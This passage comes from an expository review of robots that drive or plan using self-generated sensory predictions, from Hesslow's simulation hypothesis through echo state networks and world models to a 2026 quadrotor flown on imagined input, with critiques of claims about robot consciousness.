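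Simulation might explain why people act and talk as though they had an inner world, but Chalmers also asks why any of this comes with experience. The symposium paper needed to answer that question before crediting a robot with "subjective experience". The 2012 review makes no such claim for the robot.

In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, Manzotti and Chella (2018) argue that researchers behind other theories propose a mechanism that is easier to understand than consciousness, then water down consciousness until the mechanism can explain it. Hesslow's step from experience to the "appearance" of an inner world fits this description well. Manzotti and Chella add that nobody has claimed that anything close to a feeling has occurred in an artefact. They had apparently forgotten an exception, the symposium paper, which was published in a volume they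 edited.

Ziemke took a very different view from his two former co-authors. In the chapter *What's life got to do with it?* (2007), he argued that researchers had neglected the role of the living body in consciousness. As Aleksander, Awret and colleagues summarise his argument in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (2008), an organism builds and maintains itself, whereas other processes make a robot's parts, so the "autonomy" of the two is "fundamentally different" even when they behave alike. They object that this could rule out any conscious machine that isn't biological.

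The chapter is about robots in general, but its argument would count against this one. Ziemke's *Are Robots Embodied?* had already distinguished five notions of having a body, and the strictest covers only living organisms. The robot that drove the blind lap existed only in a simulator, so it would fail even a much less strict notion that requires a physical body.

Seth takes a similar line to Ziemke's in a recent paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, which he argues depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path, but more plausible if systems become more like brains or living things. By that standard, giving Hesslow and Jirenhed's robot more responses, even the ability to draw well, would not be enough to make it conscious.

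## Later robots that ran on their own predictions, 2004 to 2026

The blind lap showed that a robot could drive on input it generated itself, but not why this worked. Ziemke and colleagues had no comparison with robots that lost their sensor input and got nothing in its place. A group in Maastricht made this comparison on a much simpler task in 2004, before Ziemke and colleagues' journal paper appeared.

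In *Categorisation through internal simulation of perception and behaviour*, Van Dartel, Postma and van den Herik evolved simulated robots that slid along the bottom of a grid while objects fell towards them. The robots had to catch small objects and avoid large ones, using four sensors that registered only whether something was overhead. The researchers cut off the sensors for the last few steps of each fall. Only some robots had extra outputs that fed back into their sensor inputs.

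The feedback gave feed-forward robots a small advantage. Recurrent robots gained nothing from it, apparently because their context units already carried information from one step to the next. Van Dartel and colleagues concluded that the simulation hypothesis "may be too specific" and that any kind of loop in the network may be enough.

Their result suggests that even the feed-forward robots may have used the feedback only as a memory. The score counted only catches and misses, so nothing pushed the fed-back values to resemble real sensor readings, and the researchers did not report whether they did. But each object fell for only nine time steps, and a loop that can follow an object for a few steps might not get a robot round a track.

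A year later, feedback did help a recurrent network. In *Symbol manipulation by internal simulation of perception and behaviour*, Van Dartel and Postma used the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the player rearranges three coloured balls on three pegs in as few moves as possible. With 14 hidden units, networks with and without feedback both solved at least 95% of the problems, but those with feedback needed significantly fewer moves.

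The feedback network could generate "expected" arrangements of the balls before it moved one. In the example Van Dartel and Postma analysed, most of these arrangements either matched the current one or never occurred. The network generated the arrangement for the winning move eight times before making it. They took this repetition as a sign that the loop was building up enough activation to trigger the move, rather than looking ahead. So feedback can help a network plan even when much of that feedback isn't predictive.

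### A robot with realistic predictions

A robot whose self-generated input resembled its real input would be better evidence for simulation. Svensson and colleagues produced one in 2009 with a simulated e-puck, a round robot 70 mm across. Its eight infrared sensors had a range of about 6 cm, barely longer than that of the 2001 robots that missed their turns. The track was again a square of four equal corridors.

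The controller was an echo state network, a type of recurrent network in which most of the connections are random and never change. It had 150 units in the middle, each connected to about a fifth of the others. At every time step, each unit computed

yᵢ(t + 1) = tanh(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t) + uᵢ(t))

where yⱼ is the activity of another unit, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from it, and uᵢ is the input from outside the middle layer. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

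The researchers scaled the random weights so that the effect of any input gradually died away. If 80% of the effect survived each step, for example, about 1% would be left after 20 steps. The e-puck's network had a memory of roughly 20 steps.

Training changed only the connections from these 150 units to ten outputs, which predicted the eight sensor readings and two wheel speeds at the next time step. During training, a hand-written program rather than the network drove the robot round the track. After every step, a simple rule adjusted the output weights to reduce the prediction error.

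The blind runs used two modes. In "blind sensory" mode, the network's predictions replaced the sensor readings, but the written program still set the wheel speeds. In "blind all" mode, the network also controlled the wheels, so this mode is closer to the 2005 robot's blind lap.

In blind all mode, the self-generated values stayed close to the real ones for about 800 time steps, or four laps of 200 steps each. The average error for a single prediction was 0.02 per output, on a scale from 0 to 1. After those four laps, the difference grew quickly. The network still predicted walls at the corners, but at the wrong times.

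For this mode, Svensson and colleagues show the path from a run without walls. The path has roughly the right shape but is slightly skewed, partly because the written program had let the robot slide along the walls in its turns. The run shows that the network could reproduce a lap, but not that it could have kept clear of the walls. Svensson and colleagues also report, without details, successful runs with corridors of different lengths and with turns in both directions, neither of which the 2005 experiment had included.

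### Why long chains drift

A small error in each prediction can have very different effects over a long chain. Suppose that each step adds a new error ε and multiplies the error it inherits by a factor a:

e(t + 1) = a · e(t) + ε

If ε is 0.02 and a is 0.8, the error levels off at 0.1. If a is 1, the error reaches 1 after 50 steps. The error grows faster if a is greater than 1.

Both kinds of behaviour can occur in a robot that repeats a lap. A well-trained network may pull a slightly distorted pattern back towards the one it has learned, so errors in the pattern stay small. But nothing corrects a lap that runs early, because it looks just like one that runs on time. If the e-puck's simulated lap took 198 steps instead of 200, the corners would come eight steps early after four laps. With working sensors, the robot could correct its timing at every corner.

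This could also help explain why some models drift and others do not. *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* reports that errors built up along the chain of predictions in a robot by Hoffmann and Möller, but not in Baldassarre's model.

### Was it the memory?

Svensson and colleagues think the network's memory may explain why the e-puck's predictions were realistic. The memory lasted longer than the stretches in which the robot sensed no corner wall, so some trace of the last corner always remained. The 2005 modules had no memory, but the robots also differed in many other ways.

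| | 2001 | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor range | about 55 mm | about 30 cm | about 6 cm |
| Network | recurrent, 3 hidden units | two feed-forward modules | echo state, 150 units |
| Training goal for predictions | accuracy | good blind driving | accuracy |
| Source of the behaviour during training | evolved network | evolved network | written program |
| Blind runs | missed most turns | over 100 steps, unrealistic input | about 800 steps, realistic input |

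The 2001 robots also had a memory, though a very small one, and still failed. The training goal may matter at least as much as memory. The e-puck's network, unlike the 2005 robot's, received a correction whenever its predictions differed from the real values.

An experiment with a simulated racing car gives better evidence on this point, because the car, the sensors and the driving network stayed the same. *Sensorless but not senseless* (Togelius, 2007) describes a car whose sensors cut out at irregular intervals, while a second network filled the gaps. When Togelius and his colleagues trained this second network to predict the next sensor reading, its predictions were fairly accurate, but the car drove badly. When they instead evolved the network to help the car drive, the car drove much better, although the predictions were extremely inaccurate.

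The two versions differed in training method as well as goal, so this comparison is also imperfect. Still, it suggests that predictions become realistic mainly when training rewards realism. Memory may determine whether a robot can also drive using realistic predictions. Togelius thinks the accurate networks failed because a single previous state and action gave them too little information. The e-puck's network had traces of about 20 steps.

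The evolved networks also worked on new tracks, but not with other driving networks. Togelius saw this as a further sign that they were compensating for the behavior of one driving network rather than predicting. In 2005, Jirenhed had similarly evolved each prediction module to suit one sensorimotor module.

### Longer steps and new routes

One attraction of the robot that Stening, Jacobsson and Ziemke presented in the AISB proceedings was that it made fewer predictions, which might help if errors build up with each one. The robot followed the walls of two connected rooms while one network sorted its sensor and wheel values into three categories, which corresponded to following a wall, turning left at a corner and driving through the corridor. A second network predicted which category would come next and how long it would last. One lap took about 400 time steps but only 16 steps from one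 category to the next.

After ten changes of category, the robot stopped and the second network continued on its own predictions. It produced the right sequence of categories for the rest of that lap and further laps. Its times for corners were about right, but its times for walls were often far off.

Both rooms produce the same eight categories in the same order, so the sequence is less impressive than it sounds. The simulated times also repeat after every eight categories, although the robot actually spent about six seconds on most walls in the large room and about three in the small one. The network in effect simulated the same room over and over. With five categories, the best network could not predict the whole sequence even one step ahead, and the researchers say their simulations were not accurate enough for blind driving.

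Other robots used simulation to make a choice. Schenck, Hasenbein and Möller (2016), in *Detecting Affordances by Visuomotor Simulation*, had a real wheeled robot look at an arrangement of obstacles and determine whether it could get through. One model generated a movement, another predicted where the obstacles would then appear in the camera image, and the two repeated this while the robot stood still. The robot classed the arrangement as a corridor if any simulated route led through, and as a dead end if none did.

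It could reliably distinguish the two. After 50 chained predictions, the predicted horizontal position of an obstacle was off by an average of 35.5 pixels in an image 1,571 pixels wide. The researchers measured this error on the same movement sequences that supplied the training data, so it may be somewhat larger on new ones.

*Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen*, which Ziemke co-authored, describes a simulated robot that came closer to what Hesslow had in mind. A person first steered it along three routes through an apartment, four times each. The program stored short sequences of laser readings and movements, and what followed each one. If a short sequence had led to different outcomes, the program stored a longer one. The researchers then combined each of the three starting points with each of the three destinations, which gave six routes the robot had never travelled.

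The robot attempted all nine routes 20 times with its sensors and wheels working, and 20 times in simulation while it stood still:

| | Driving | Simulating |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the right destination | 65% | 75% |
| Reached a wrong destination | 29% | 7% |
| Reached no destination | 6% | 18% |

Unlike the robot in the 2005 experiment, this one could generate movements without carrying them out, and it could combine parts of known routes into new ones. On the way from the bed to the kitchen, for instance, it began as if heading for the television and then switched to a route that led to the kitchen.

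The success rate was higher in simulation, but the robot could not necessarily have followed all these routes. The researchers judged where each simulation ended by looking at a plot of it, and a simulated robot can reach its destination while skipping places along the way. A typical simulation from the bed to the elevator skipped the corridor because the view at a doorway resembled the view at the elevator, and it took 18 seconds, compared with 29 for the real trip. On another route, the simulated robot lingered in the storage room and took 30 seconds instead of 18.

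### Learned world models

Prediction has since become much more common in robotics, usually under the name "world models". A learned world model is a network that learns from experience how an agent's surroundings change when the agent acts.

*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) is the clearest parallel to the 2005 training method. At each time step, Freeman, Metz and Ha gave their simulated agent a real observation with a certain probability, and otherwise its model's prediction. Training rewarded only success at the task and never compared the predictions with real observations. They mention the racing-car experiment as similar work.

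One agent had to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart and balance it. It could do this when it received real observations only 10% of the time, and at 5% it succeeded in about half of its attempts. Another agent could still drive round randomly generated racetracks when it missed 70% of the frames. The gaps between observations were usually short, though. At 10%, the chance of a gap of 30 steps or more after any given observation is only about 4%.

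As in 2005, the models made errors that did little harm. In one model, the pole came to rest at a slant. But Freeman and colleagues also tested whether such models had captured anything real, by training new controllers entirely inside them and then giving these controllers the actual task. Some could swing up the pole in the actual task and balance it briefly. A similar test in 2005 could have helped to show whether the prediction module had learned anything about the track beyond the rhythm of a lap.

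They also recognised the problem van Dartel and colleagues had raised. A powerful enough controller could use the model simply as a memory, making the whole system "a strange sort of recurrent network". They usually kept their controllers small to prevent this.

Most robots with world models use predictions for training, not to replace their sensors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how the DreamerV3 method learns a model from real experience and then trains a controller on sequences the model generates. DayDreamer applies this approach to physical robots. Errors in the model can carry over into the controller's behavior, so another method, MBPO, keeps the generated sequences short and starts them from real situations.

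In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) used a model's predictions to fly a real quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. They had trained the model and controller in simulation with DreamerV3. The model has a recurrent memory and learns to reproduce the drone's depth images and state, including its position and speed.

In one test, the controller received 2.5 seconds of real input and then only predictions. The drone still flew past two obstacles and finished near its target, which was 12 metres from the start. In a longer corridor, the controller alternated between 2.5 seconds of real input and five seconds of predictions. The drone covered 24.7 metres in 27.9 seconds without a collision, and flew 76% of the distance on predictions alone. The average squared error of the predictions rose from 0.030 in the first half second to 0.048 after five seconds, then fell when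 real input returned.

The drone probably still used some sensors during the flight, because a separate autopilot carried out the controller's commands and presumably used its own motion sensors to keep the drone stable. But the flight resembles Lee and Thomson's experiments more closely than the 2005 lap does, because the drone saw what lay ahead and then had to rely on what it had seen for a few seconds.

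Zanatta and colleagues cite none of the Swedish work, so there is no sign that it influenced them. They did test whether training on a single layout is enough, which Ziemke and colleagues had left open. With the sensors on, a controller trained on one fixed layout failed all three trials in an L-shaped corridor, while three controllers trained on more varied layouts succeeded every time. In simulation, the controller that flew best did not belong to the model that had predicted most accurately across layouts before the controllers were trained.
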